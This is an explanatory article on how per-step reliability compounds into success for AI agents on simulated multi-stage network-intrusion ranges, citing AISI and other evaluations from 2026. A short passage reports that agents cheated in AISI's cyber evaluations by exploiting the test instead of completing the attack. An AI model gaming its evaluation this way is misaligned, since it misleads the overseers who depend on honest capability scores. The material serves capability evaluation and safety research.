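# How Per-Step Reliability Shapes AI Success on Multi-Stage Cyber Tasks

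## What is a multi-stage cyber task, and how are AI systems tested on one?

A multi-stage cyber task is a series of steps on a computer network, each of which must succeed before the next can begin. The usual example is an intrusion. Someone who wants to steal a company's confidential records seldom starts on the machine that holds them. The intruder has to find out what is on the network, gain access to a machine, move from that machine to others, and finally reach the database and copy the records out. Security specialists call this sequence an attack chain. An intruder who gets stuck at the second machine gets no records, no matter how skilled they are at the later steps.

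Each step depends on the ones before it, so an AI system is less likely, often much less likely, to finish a whole attack than to complete any one step. A system that rarely fails at a single step can still fail at most attacks.

Governments and developers have practical reasons to care how often such systems do finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber abilities since 2023. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions. One is that it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

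### The agent, the run and the budget

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything on a network, it needs a surrounding program called a scaffold. The model and scaffold together make up an agent, which works in a loop. The model reads the goal and the record of what has happened so far, then writes a command. The scaffold runs the command on a computer and adds the output to the record, which the model reads before writing the next command. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes the agent that AISI used for its large network tests as a plain version of this loop. The agent is "ReAct-style", meaning that the model alternates written reasoning with actions, and it has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing.

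A run is one attempt at a whole task. It begins at a fixed starting position and ends when the agent reaches the objective, fails in a way it cannot repair, or uses up its budget. The same model behaves differently each time it attempts the same task, so evaluators do several runs, typically five or ten on AISI's large tests, and report the results across all of them.

Evaluators state the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text (a word or part of a word) in which a language model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model takes in, everything it puts out, and the reasoning it produces along the way. The model goes back over the record at every turn, so the reading alone mounts up quickly, which helps to explain a figure that would otherwise look absurd: AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one run through a simulated network. With Claude Opus 4.6, a model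 from the developer Anthropic, a run of that size cost roughly $85 at advertised prices, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Because a record that long is more text than a model can consider at once, the scaffold periodically replaces the older part with a summary that the model writes. The summary can leave out a detail that the agent needs later, so a long task also tests how well the agent keeps track of its own work.

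Many failed runs are stalls, in which the agent breaks nothing but stops advancing and keeps issuing commands until its budget runs out. AISI cautions that a chart of progress does not show whether the agent lacked the skill for the next step or was unable to sustain a long plan.

### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

Many cyber tests of AI systems are far smaller than an attack chain. A narrow task is a self-contained test of one skill, and the most common kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, which comes from competitions among human hackers. As *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains, the agent connects to a vulnerable server on which the evaluators have hidden a string of characters, called the flag, and it scores if it returns that string. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare two strings. But the result is all or nothing, so an evaluator who wants to know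 how close a failed agent came has to read the log of its commands.

AISI keeps a suite of 96 narrow tasks that test skills such as cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). It grades them by difficulty, from tasks that a technically minded non-specialist could solve to tasks for people with ten or more years in security. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* When AISI compares models over time, it normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the allowance for a run through a simulated network. It keeps the limit low so that results from different years are comparable, and accepts that this understates what the models can do.

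Ghanem argues that capture-the-flag challenges leave out most of what makes an intrusion long. The typical challenge consists of a handful of containers (lightweight, isolated computing environments) that can all connect to one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. It has few false trails. It also requires little of the patient searching that a real network demands, because people who play for fun would find that tedious. He thinks the tedious parts are among the most informative, since models and humans may get stuck in different places.

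Evaluators therefore build cyber ranges, simulated networks of several machines on which an agent can attempt a whole chain. A range has separate sections with barriers between them, and the agent may have to turn back or use something it found in one section in another. Ghanem describes AISI's approach as nesting complete virtual computers inside powerful physical servers, which allows a mix of operating systems and realistic barriers. He also prefers ranges that people design as a whole over ranges that software assembles from stock parts. Links between machines, such as a document on one that reveals how another part of the network works, join separate exercises into a chain, and they are hard to add to an assembled range.

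In *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gives another reason to test whole chains. It says models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. The company gives no figures for this, but if it is right, scores on narrow tasks will overstate how often an agent finishes a chain of similar tasks.

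### Three tests of whole chains

The range that appears most often in this field is AISI's "The Last Ones". It simulates a company network of about 20 machines on 4 subnets, which are sections of a network with controlled traffic between them. The attack has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, an average of a little under 40 minutes a step. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in, which in a real intrusion might involve deceiving an employee. No defenders watch the network or respond to the attack.

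Published descriptions differ slightly on where the chain ends. McFadyen and colleagues give the objective as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database, while AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack as continuing to "full network takeover". The range has become something of a common benchmark. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly used it to test a model from the developer Moonshot AI for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

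AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI notes that the range also includes ordinary office-style computing, where an agent can get stuck without showing what it could do with the industrial equipment.

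Irregular's CyScenarioBench instead uses branching scenarios based on real incidents. Irregular extracts the decisions the attackers faced and maps them as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to an objective. Each point on the tree has preconditions, such as an access right the agent must already hold, and the route branches at many points. Irregular then builds a new environment around the tree, in some cases with simulated employees and monitoring tools that react to the agent. It keeps the scenarios private so that no model can have been trained on them. It tests at three levels: a single task, one path along a branch, and a full campaign with several possible paths.

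Branches matter for any argument about reliability because an agent that fails on one branch of a tree may be able to back out and try another, whereas one failed step on a strict chain ends the attempt. Irregular calls its account of the benchmark a working draft and acknowledges that its tools for tracking how errors build up over a long scenario are still coarse. The company still uses the benchmark, and ran it alongside a suite of single-skill challenges for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

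### Who decides what a step is

A step is one subtask that must succeed before the next can begin. The people who build the test largely decide what the steps are. They lay out a route through the network, choose the points at which progress is worth recording, and number them. The agent plays no part in these decisions. McFadyen and colleagues report that on The Last Ones, the model learned whether it had completed the whole task but received no signal of partial progress.

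The 32 steps of The Last Ones fall into 9 milestones, which are named groups of steps that evaluators use to measure how far a run gets. Even McFadyen and colleagues, who are among the people closest to the range, use the two terms loosely, writing of 32 steps in 9 milestones in one place and of "32 milestones" in another.

The builders could have divided the same attack into steps differently. For example, "gain access to the second machine" can count as one step or as four: find the machine, identify a weakness, obtain a password, and log in. Both lists describe the same work fairly, and no natural unit determines whether an attack has 7 steps or 70.

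How evaluators divide an attack into steps has a large effect on per-step reliability, the chance that a system completes a step once it has reached it. Suppose an agent completes an attack in half of its runs, and, for simplicity, that all steps are equally hard and failures are independent. If the evaluators divide the attack into 7 steps, the agent's per-step reliability is about 90.6%. If they divide the same attack into 70 steps, the same agent's per-step reliability is about 99.0%. A statement that a model is "99% reliable per step" therefore means very little unless the reader knows how the evaluators divided the task.

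Two models tested on the same range face the same list of steps, so comparing their results is sound. Comparisons across ranges are much weaker. Cooling Tower has 7 steps and The Last Ones has 32, but that does not make Cooling Tower easier or even shorter.

Evaluators can place a step where the state of the network visibly changes, such as when the agent first controls a new machine. They can also check that at least one route through the range works. AISI lists this check among the good practices encouraged by Inspect Cyber, its toolkit for building such tests. Without it, evaluators could use a chain with an impossible step, and every model would score zero for finished runs regardless of its ability.

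Some tests have no list of steps. FrontierCyber, the newest suite in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, tests agents on real, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses and no predefined path. This is closer to what an attacker faces, but nobody can say in advance how many steps the objective requires, or tell how many of them a failed agent completed.

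### Two ways to keep score

Evaluators report results on a range in two main ways. One is the average number of steps completed per run, which McFadyen and colleagues convert into a proportion of the 32 steps. The other is the share of runs that complete the whole chain.

Two agents can complete the same number of steps on average but finish the attack at very different rates. Suppose one agent completes 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and then stalls, in all ten of its runs. Another fails at the first step in five runs and completes all 32 steps in the other five. Both average 16 completed steps, but only the second agent ever finishes the attack.

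The average shows progress and separates models even when none of them has finished a run and the share of completed runs is zero for all. But it gives every step the same weight, so an agent that gets through many easy early steps can seem halfway to success when all the hard steps are still ahead. A network's owner worries about whether the attack succeeds, and the share of completed runs measures that directly.

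Neither score gives the reliability of any particular step. To estimate that, an evaluator needs to know how many runs reached the step and how many got past it. If eight runs out of ten reach step 12 and six go on to step 13, the estimated reliability of step 12 is 75%. AISI's charts for The Last Ones plot the average number of steps against the tokens spent, with a shaded band between the worst run and the best. Readers cannot work out from these how many runs reached each step.

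## Why can a small gain per step bring a large gain in finished attacks?

An attack finishes only if every step succeeds, so its chance of finishing is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose ten runs attempt a three-step attack. Eight complete step 1, six of those complete step 2, and three of those complete step 3. The per-step reliabilities are 8/10, 6/8 and 3/6. The 8s and 6s cancel when these are multiplied, leaving 3/10, the share of runs that finished.

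### The product rule and its special case

Write p₁ for the chance of completing step 1, p₂ for the chance of completing step 2 once step 1 is done, and so on up to pₙ for the last of n steps. End-to-end success is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This is the chain rule of probability, and it applies to any chain in which each step depends on completing the one before. It holds even if the steps differ in difficulty or success at one makes success at another more likely, because each p is the chance of success among the runs that reached that step.

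The product rule holds whether or not the steps are independent, because each step's success rate counts only the runs that completed the earlier steps. Independence matters only when someone measures the steps separately and then multiplies the results. Suppose an agent works out a network's layout correctly in half of its runs and then completes both steps of a two-step chain. In the other half, it gets the layout wrong and would fail at either step. An evaluator who tests each step by itself, with fresh runs each time, finds a 50% success rate for both and multiplies them to get 25%, but the agent finishes 50% of its runs. The product rule gives the correct figure, 50% times 100%, because every run that completes step 1 has the correct layout and so completes step 2. Anyone who multiplies scores from narrow tasks to predict success on a whole chain is assuming independence, even if they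 don't say so.

If every step has the same chance p of success, the product simplifies to pⁿ. The steps of a real attack rarely have equal chances, but this formula is the best place to start because it represents an agent's whole ability as one number and so isolates the effect of length. The table applies it to a chain of 32 steps, the length of AISI's range The Last Ones. The figures are calculated from the formula and don't describe any actual model. The last column gives the average number of steps a run completes before a failure ends it.

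| Per-step reliability (p) | End-to-end success over 32 steps (P) | Average steps completed per run |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Over 32 steps, an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes about 3 attacks in 100, while one that succeeds at 99% finishes about 72. The two agents would look much alike in a short demonstration.

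Grouping the steps into milestones does not change the result. If the 9 milestones of The Last Ones each held an equal share of its steps, an agent with a 95% chance of completing each step would have about an 83% chance of completing each milestone, and again a 19% chance of completing all nine.

### From missiles to language models

Engineers used this arithmetic long before it was applied to software agents. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) describes how Germany developed the V-1 missile during the Second World War. According to post-war reports, the first ten missiles all failed, some on the launching pad and others by falling early into the English Channel, even though the builders had tried to get high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, brought in as a consultant, worked out that if a system works only when all its components work, its reliability is the product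 of theirs. A system of a hundred components that each work 99% of the time therefore works only about 37% of the time.

As in the two-step example, Lusser's law does need independence, because engineers test components one at a time and then combine the figures. People tend to miss that the law usually makes a chain of components less reliable than its weakest component. For example, two components with reliabilities of 95% and 80% make a system with a reliability of 76%.

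In March 2023 the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun used the same formula to argue against autoregressive language models, which produce text one token at a time and feed each token back in before choosing the next. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun argued that training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem, and that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive. LeCun (2024) included the line "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" in slides for a talk at Harvard, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes him making the argument again in 2025.

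The algebra is correct, but there is dispute over whether it describes real systems. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 at 0.1%. An agent that wrote a million tokens per run, with an average of one fatal error per hundred thousand, would finish about one run in 22,000. For systems that can check their work, Miranda suggests a different model, in which the system moves between on-track and off-track states and has some chance of recovering at each step. Miranda proposes an experiment to test whether this model fits real success rates better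 than the exponential curve.

LeCun's assumption that errors are fatal is doubtful for tokens, but it is much closer to true for steps in a strict attack chain, where an agent that never gets past step 12 never reaches step 13. A single step of a network attack may take an agent thousands of tokens, and the agent can mistype a command, read the error message, correct itself and still complete the step. Per-step reliability counts that step as a success, so it already includes recovery from errors within the step.

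An attacker has one network to get through, so the number of steps, n, is roughly fixed, while the per-step error rate, e, changes from one generation of models to the next. LeCun instead holds e fixed and lets n increase without limit, in which case the chance of success does go to zero. With n fixed at 32, an agent needs a per-step reliability of about 99.7% to finish nine runs in ten, which is a demanding but finite target.

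### How long a chain can an agent finish?

The formula can also run the other way. Choose a success rate s, such as 50%, and ask how many steps H an agent can string together before its chance of finishing drops to s. Set pᴴ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 90% per-step reliability has a 50% chance of finishing an attack that is between 6 and 7 steps long. That length rises to about 13.5 steps at 95% reliability, 34 at 98%, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%.

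Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state this formula as a proposition in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and build an argument on it. They make two simplifying assumptions, which they compare to LeCun's. The first is that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step. The second is that the model does not correct itself, so a single error means failure. They offer the result as an intuitive illustration, and they also show that real models' accuracy does not stay constant.

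When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate. Halving the failure rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon. The same gain in p also adds far more steps when p is already high. A rise from 80% to 81% adds about a fifth of a step to the horizon, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds about 35 steps. When p is near 1, the number of steps added per unit of p grows with the inverse square of the failure rate.

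So progress that appears to be slowing on short tests may still be rapid on long chains of steps. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles at regular intervals, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The per-step reliability required rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%. Each gain is smaller than the last, and the final doubling takes only about one percentage point. Scores on a single-step benchmark would level off near the maximum while the chains that the model could finish kept doubling in length. Sinha and colleagues argue that such diminishing returns per step are compatible with the exponential growth that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in 2025 for the length of software tasks that models complete half the time. This does not show that rising per-step reliability produced METR's trend, since other things could also lengthen the tasks a model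 can do.

LeCun uses the formula's exponent to explain why he expects failure on long tasks, while Sinha and colleagues use it to show the value of small gains in accuracy. Both readings are correct as algebra. The disagreement is over how far developers can reduce the error rate, which the formula does not determine.

### What a better step is worth

For an attack of fixed length, two rules of thumb estimate how much end-to-end success rises when the steps improve, one using per-step reliability and the other using the per-step failure rate.

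Raising the per-step success rate p by 1% of its value raises P, the chance of finishing an n-step attack, by about n% of its value, because the gain applies at every step. On a 7-step chain, P rises by about 7%. On a 32-step chain, the estimate is 32%, but the actual rise is about 37% because the gains compound. An agent that improved from 95% to 95.95% per step would finish about 27% of 32-step attacks instead of 19%. The rule is useful for small changes, but once p is above about 99%, it cannot rise by another 1%.

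The other, more revealing rule concerns the failure rate. Halving the failure rate at every step raises end-to-end success to about its square root. If a step fails with chance f, it succeeds with chance 1 − f, or 1 − f/2 after the improvement. Two improved steps in a row succeed with chance (1 − f/2)² = 1 − f + f²/4, which is close to 1 − f when f is small. Two improved steps are therefore about as risky as one old step, and a chain of n improved steps is about as risky as a chain of n/2 old ones. Its success rate is about the square root of P, the success rate of the original n-step chain.

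In the table, halving the per-step failure rate raises end-to-end success to roughly the square root of its earlier value. Going from 90% to 95% reliability per step raises end-to-end success from 3.4% to 19.4%, close to the square root of 3.4%, which is 18.5%. Going from 98% to 99% raises it from 52.4% to 72.5%, and the square root of 52.4% is 72.4%.

Unlike pⁿ, the square-root rule does not include n. If a model fails half as often at each step, its chance of finishing the attack rises from P to about √P, however finely evaluators divide the attack. The steps do not have to be equally hard, as long as every failure rate is fairly small and all of them halve. An improvement that reaches only some of the steps does less, and it does very little if it misses a bottleneck step, one so much less reliable than the rest that it largely determines the result.

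How much difference a halving makes depends on where the agent starts:

| End-to-end success before | After halving the failure rate at every step | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 16 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 81% | 90% | 9 |

If P is the chance of finishing an attack, one halving raises it by √P − P. With x = √P, this gain is x − x², which is largest at x = ½, or P = 25%, where the halving raises the share of finished attacks from a quarter to half. The gain shrinks to almost nothing as P approaches 0% or 100%. For example, the same improvement raises 98% to only 99%. It raises 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold increase that ten runs would probably not reveal.

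If an agent finishes 1% of attacks, repeatedly halving its per-step failure rate raises that share to 10%, then 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%, which traces a stretched S-shaped curve. Even if developers made these halvings at a steady pace, people who watched only finished attacks would see a long quiet period, a few months or years of rapid change, and then a plateau.

By the same rule, P falls to P² when the number of equally hard steps doubles, so an agent that finishes half of its attacks on one network would finish a quarter on a network with a chain twice as long.

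### What happens when models carry out long chains

Sinha and colleagues tested how far models get when a task's length is the only difficulty. They separated planning, which is deciding what steps to take, from execution, which is carrying those steps out. A model may fail a long task because it lacks the plan, lacks some piece of knowledge, or makes a mistake while carrying out a step. To isolate execution mistakes, the researchers gave the models the plan and the knowledge.

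The task is to keep a running sum. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers between −99 and 99. The total starts at zero. At each turn the experimenters name a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the total and report the result. If the first word stands for 46 and the next for −64, the correct answers are 46 and then −18. The experimenters choose the words and the dictionary stays in view, so the model doesn't need to plan or to recall facts from training. Quite small models can do a single step.

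The main comparison covered two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were close to perfect on the first step, but accuracy over the whole sequence fell fast. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was below 50% within 15 turns.

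That figure can be used to check the formula. If per-step reliability were constant, a model with a 50% chance of completing 15 steps would be about 95.5% reliable at each one. But Qwen3-32B started near 100%, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way. Sinha and colleagues confirm that it did, in part because models make more errors when their earlier errors are in their context. The model's accuracy on the first step was therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on the fifteenth.

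Larger models kept going for considerably more turns, even when a smaller model was just as good on the first step. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family, but the gains from size did not appear to be tapering off.

In a follow-up test, the models were almost perfect over long sequences when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Adding each new number to a running total was harder, and combining that with the lookup was harder still. The models had trouble keeping track of a changing state while doing something else. Tests of the separate skills don't measure this, so they may not predict how well a model handles a chain of steps. An agent inside a network also has to keep track of passwords, machine names and routes while doing other work.

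For the leading models of the time, the experimenters instead measured how many words a model could take in one go, each word counting as one step, and still return the correct sum at least 80% of the time. Among "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that had to answer without reasoning, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed no more than six. These results are from 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations.

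If the horizon formula held exactly, a score of 2,176 steps at 80% success would imply a per-step reliability of about 99.99%, or one error in roughly 10,000 steps. A score of 120 steps would imply about 99.81%, or one error in roughly 540. With a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step, one model could complete tasks about 18 times as long as the other at the same success rate.

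The running sum is very different from a network attack. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. A real task offers many possible actions and often several correct plans, and their scoring gives no credit to a model that makes an error and then repairs it. In the single-turn version, a model could also in principle add the numbers in parallel instead of in order. Sinha and colleagues repeated that version with chains of matrix multiplications, which do not lend themselves to this shortcut, and got similar results.

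Later papers present evidence both for and against compounding. *LEAD* (2026) also supplied models with the solution strategy and barred them from using tools. It reports that accuracy still degrades rapidly over long sequences of simple steps, and that larger models improve on individual steps without removing the compounding. This result does not contradict Sinha and colleagues. The formula predicts it, because a larger model has a higher p, but pⁿ still falls with n, only later. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents its result as evidence against what it calls the pⁿ "wall". It worked through MD5, a standard procedure that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, as a sequence of 196 tool calls, each dependent on the ones before. A correct result at that length is impressive, but it does not refute the formula, because an agent with 99.9% reliability per step would finish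 82% of 196-step chains.

A success curve with a different shape from pⁿ would refute the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment. These findings are reason enough to treat pⁿ as a baseline and to look for ways real chains depart from it.

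### Why finished attacks can seem to appear from nowhere

A similar curve appears in the long argument over "emergent abilities" in language models. Researchers had noticed that on some tasks small models scored close to zero, while models past a certain size abruptly began to succeed. No one could predict this jump from the small models' results, so dangerous abilities that emerged the same way would arrive without warning.

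In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to how answers were scored. Their model uses the same product rule. Suppose the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with the size of the model. If the score requires all L tokens of an answer to be right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly the per-token chance to the power L. For a five-token answer, raising the per-token chance from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the share of fully correct answers from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong tokens in those same answers falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, so the apparent jump comes from the all-or-nothing score.

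Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, with problems such as adding two four-digit numbers. The models showed the familiar jump when scored on exact answers, but improved smoothly when scored on how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right. The team also generated many more test problems and found that the small models' success rate was low but above zero, which the original tests had too few problems to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also made a sudden new ability appear in image classifiers that improved steadily, by giving credit only when a network labelled every image in a set correctly.

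The share of completed runs on a cyber range is the same kind of score, with 32 steps in place of five tokens. If successive models had per-step reliabilities of 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%, the average number of steps completed per run would climb steadily, from 4 to 9 to 15 to 23. In five runs each, the 80% model would almost certainly finish none, the 90% model would have an 84% chance of finishing none, the 95% model might finish one, and the 98% model would probably finish two or three. Someone who tracked only finished runs would see little warning before a model could take over a network, but the average would show progress from the second model on.

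Schaeffer and colleagues accept that errors are not really independent, and they write that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. Several replies have pursued that possibility.

One reply is that the strict score is often the one that matters. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and has little use for 37 even though it is close. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete in training, whose jump height increases gradually while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, consist of a series of such hurdles, so the sharp curve describes something real about what a model can accomplish. This is surely true of network attacks, where completing 31 of 32 steps does not mean stealing 97%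 of the records. A sudden rise in finished attacks therefore brings a sudden rise in harm, whether or not the model itself changed abruptly.

Another reply is that some jumps remain even when scoring isn't all-or-nothing. Wei gives examples from BIG-Bench in which metrics with partial credit still turn sharply upwards at the same model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions during training, scoring them on the probability they assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise sharply once the training loss, a general measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

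*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests that chance affects when a model acquires a skill. It compared ten copies of a model at each of several sizes, with copies of the same size differing only in their random starting point. On a simple repetition task, some of the smallest copies learned the skill and others never did, while all ten succeeded at each size from 160 million parameters up. Copies of the same size learned it at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The test uses an all-or-nothing rule, counting a skill as present when the model's top prediction is correct, so it cannot show how abrupt the underlying change was.

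The completion rate on an attack chain can jump because many steps each became slightly more reliable, or because the model gained one skill that a particular step required. These two causes call for different forecasts, but the completion rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

For this reason, it helps to report partial progress next to the strict score. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather and organise information on the web, describes the share of fully correct tasks as "too coarse" for tasks this hard. It also reports the share of checkpoints an agent completes in full, the average fraction of each checkpoint it gets right, and the fraction of all steps it gets right. McFadyen and colleagues similarly score progress through the milestones in The Last Ones.

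Partial scores are of limited use for forecasting. Wei objected that no one had shown that a smooth measure could predict when the strict one would rise sharply, and Windows on Theory adds that people often don't know how to break a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. Cyber ranges are easier to forecast because their builders wrote down the steps in advance and the product rule connects those steps to the outcome. But the rule requires a reliability for every step. If no run has got past step 16 of 32, there is no data on the later steps, and forecasters have to guess their reliability.

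## What have tests of whole attack chains found?

Before April 2026, no model had finished a run of The Last Ones. AISI had tested seven models on its two ranges early in the year, and Claude Opus 4.6 got furthest, completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. By December, two OpenAI models had finished every uninterrupted run on a network that AISI had built to be considerably harder.

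### The first finished runs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI gave it ten runs on The Last Ones, again with up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the full test in three runs and averaged 22 steps.

The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed. The seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the rise from that average to Mythos Preview's 22 therefore came from the finished runs.

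A modest improvement, rather than a new ability, may explain the rise from no finished runs to three in ten. A model that finishes 9% of its runs on average has about a 39% chance of finishing none in ten. If its failure rate then halves at every step, the square-root rule gives a success rate of 30%. AISI's scores are compatible with this explanation but do not show that it is correct, and samples of ten runs leave wide margins of error.

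Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, because it got stuck in the sections that simulate ordinary office computing.

A few weeks later, AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs and did not complete Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It was the second model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one developer's models. In May, AISI gave the score as 3 of 10 without explaining the change, but a difference of one run in ten is too small to affect any comparison between models.

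The May results also included a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Halving the failure rate at every step would raise a 30% success rate to about 55%, so going from 3 to 6 completed runs on The Last Ones takes only slightly more than one halving. AISI pointed out that a later version of the same model can bring a notable jump without a new release.

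| Reported (2026) | Model | The Last Ones, runs finished | Cooling Tower, runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | none |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | none |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. AISI's first scores for the two models, 3 of 10 and 2 of 10, are too close to show which is better. The newer Mythos checkpoint's score of 6 of 10 suggests that Mythos leads, but ten runs each are too few to be confident.

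Comparisons with older models are weaker still. In AISI's April chart, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs at the full budget, while Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two of OpenAI's Codex models had only five. AISI stopped Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o at 10 million tokens. Since models made more progress with larger budgets, part of the performance gap between those two and the newest models is due to their smaller budget.

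AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check that an agent finished a run by attacking the network and not by exploiting the test.

### Open-weight models stall partway

In July 2026, AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model attempted The Last Ones ten times, with up to 100 million tokens.

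GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI had tested, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models for cyber work even when it was released.

Both models ranked higher on narrow tasks. AISI gave them five attempts at each of 70 such tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, although it fell behind Opus 4.6 on a chain.

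Compounding would produce that pattern. Two models with per-step reliabilities of 97% and 98% would be hard to tell apart on 70 tasks, yet over 32 equally hard steps they would finish 38% and 52% of their runs. But GLM-5.2 kept level with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stopped, rather than falling behind gradually. That looks more like a single obstacle that Opus 4.6 could get past but GLM-5.2 usually could not. The chart alone is not enough to confirm this, and AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has so few ranges.

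AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of the two Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In a joint test the same month, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, another model whose developer planned to release its weights, also trailed the leading closed models from the United States.

### Single skills and whole scenarios

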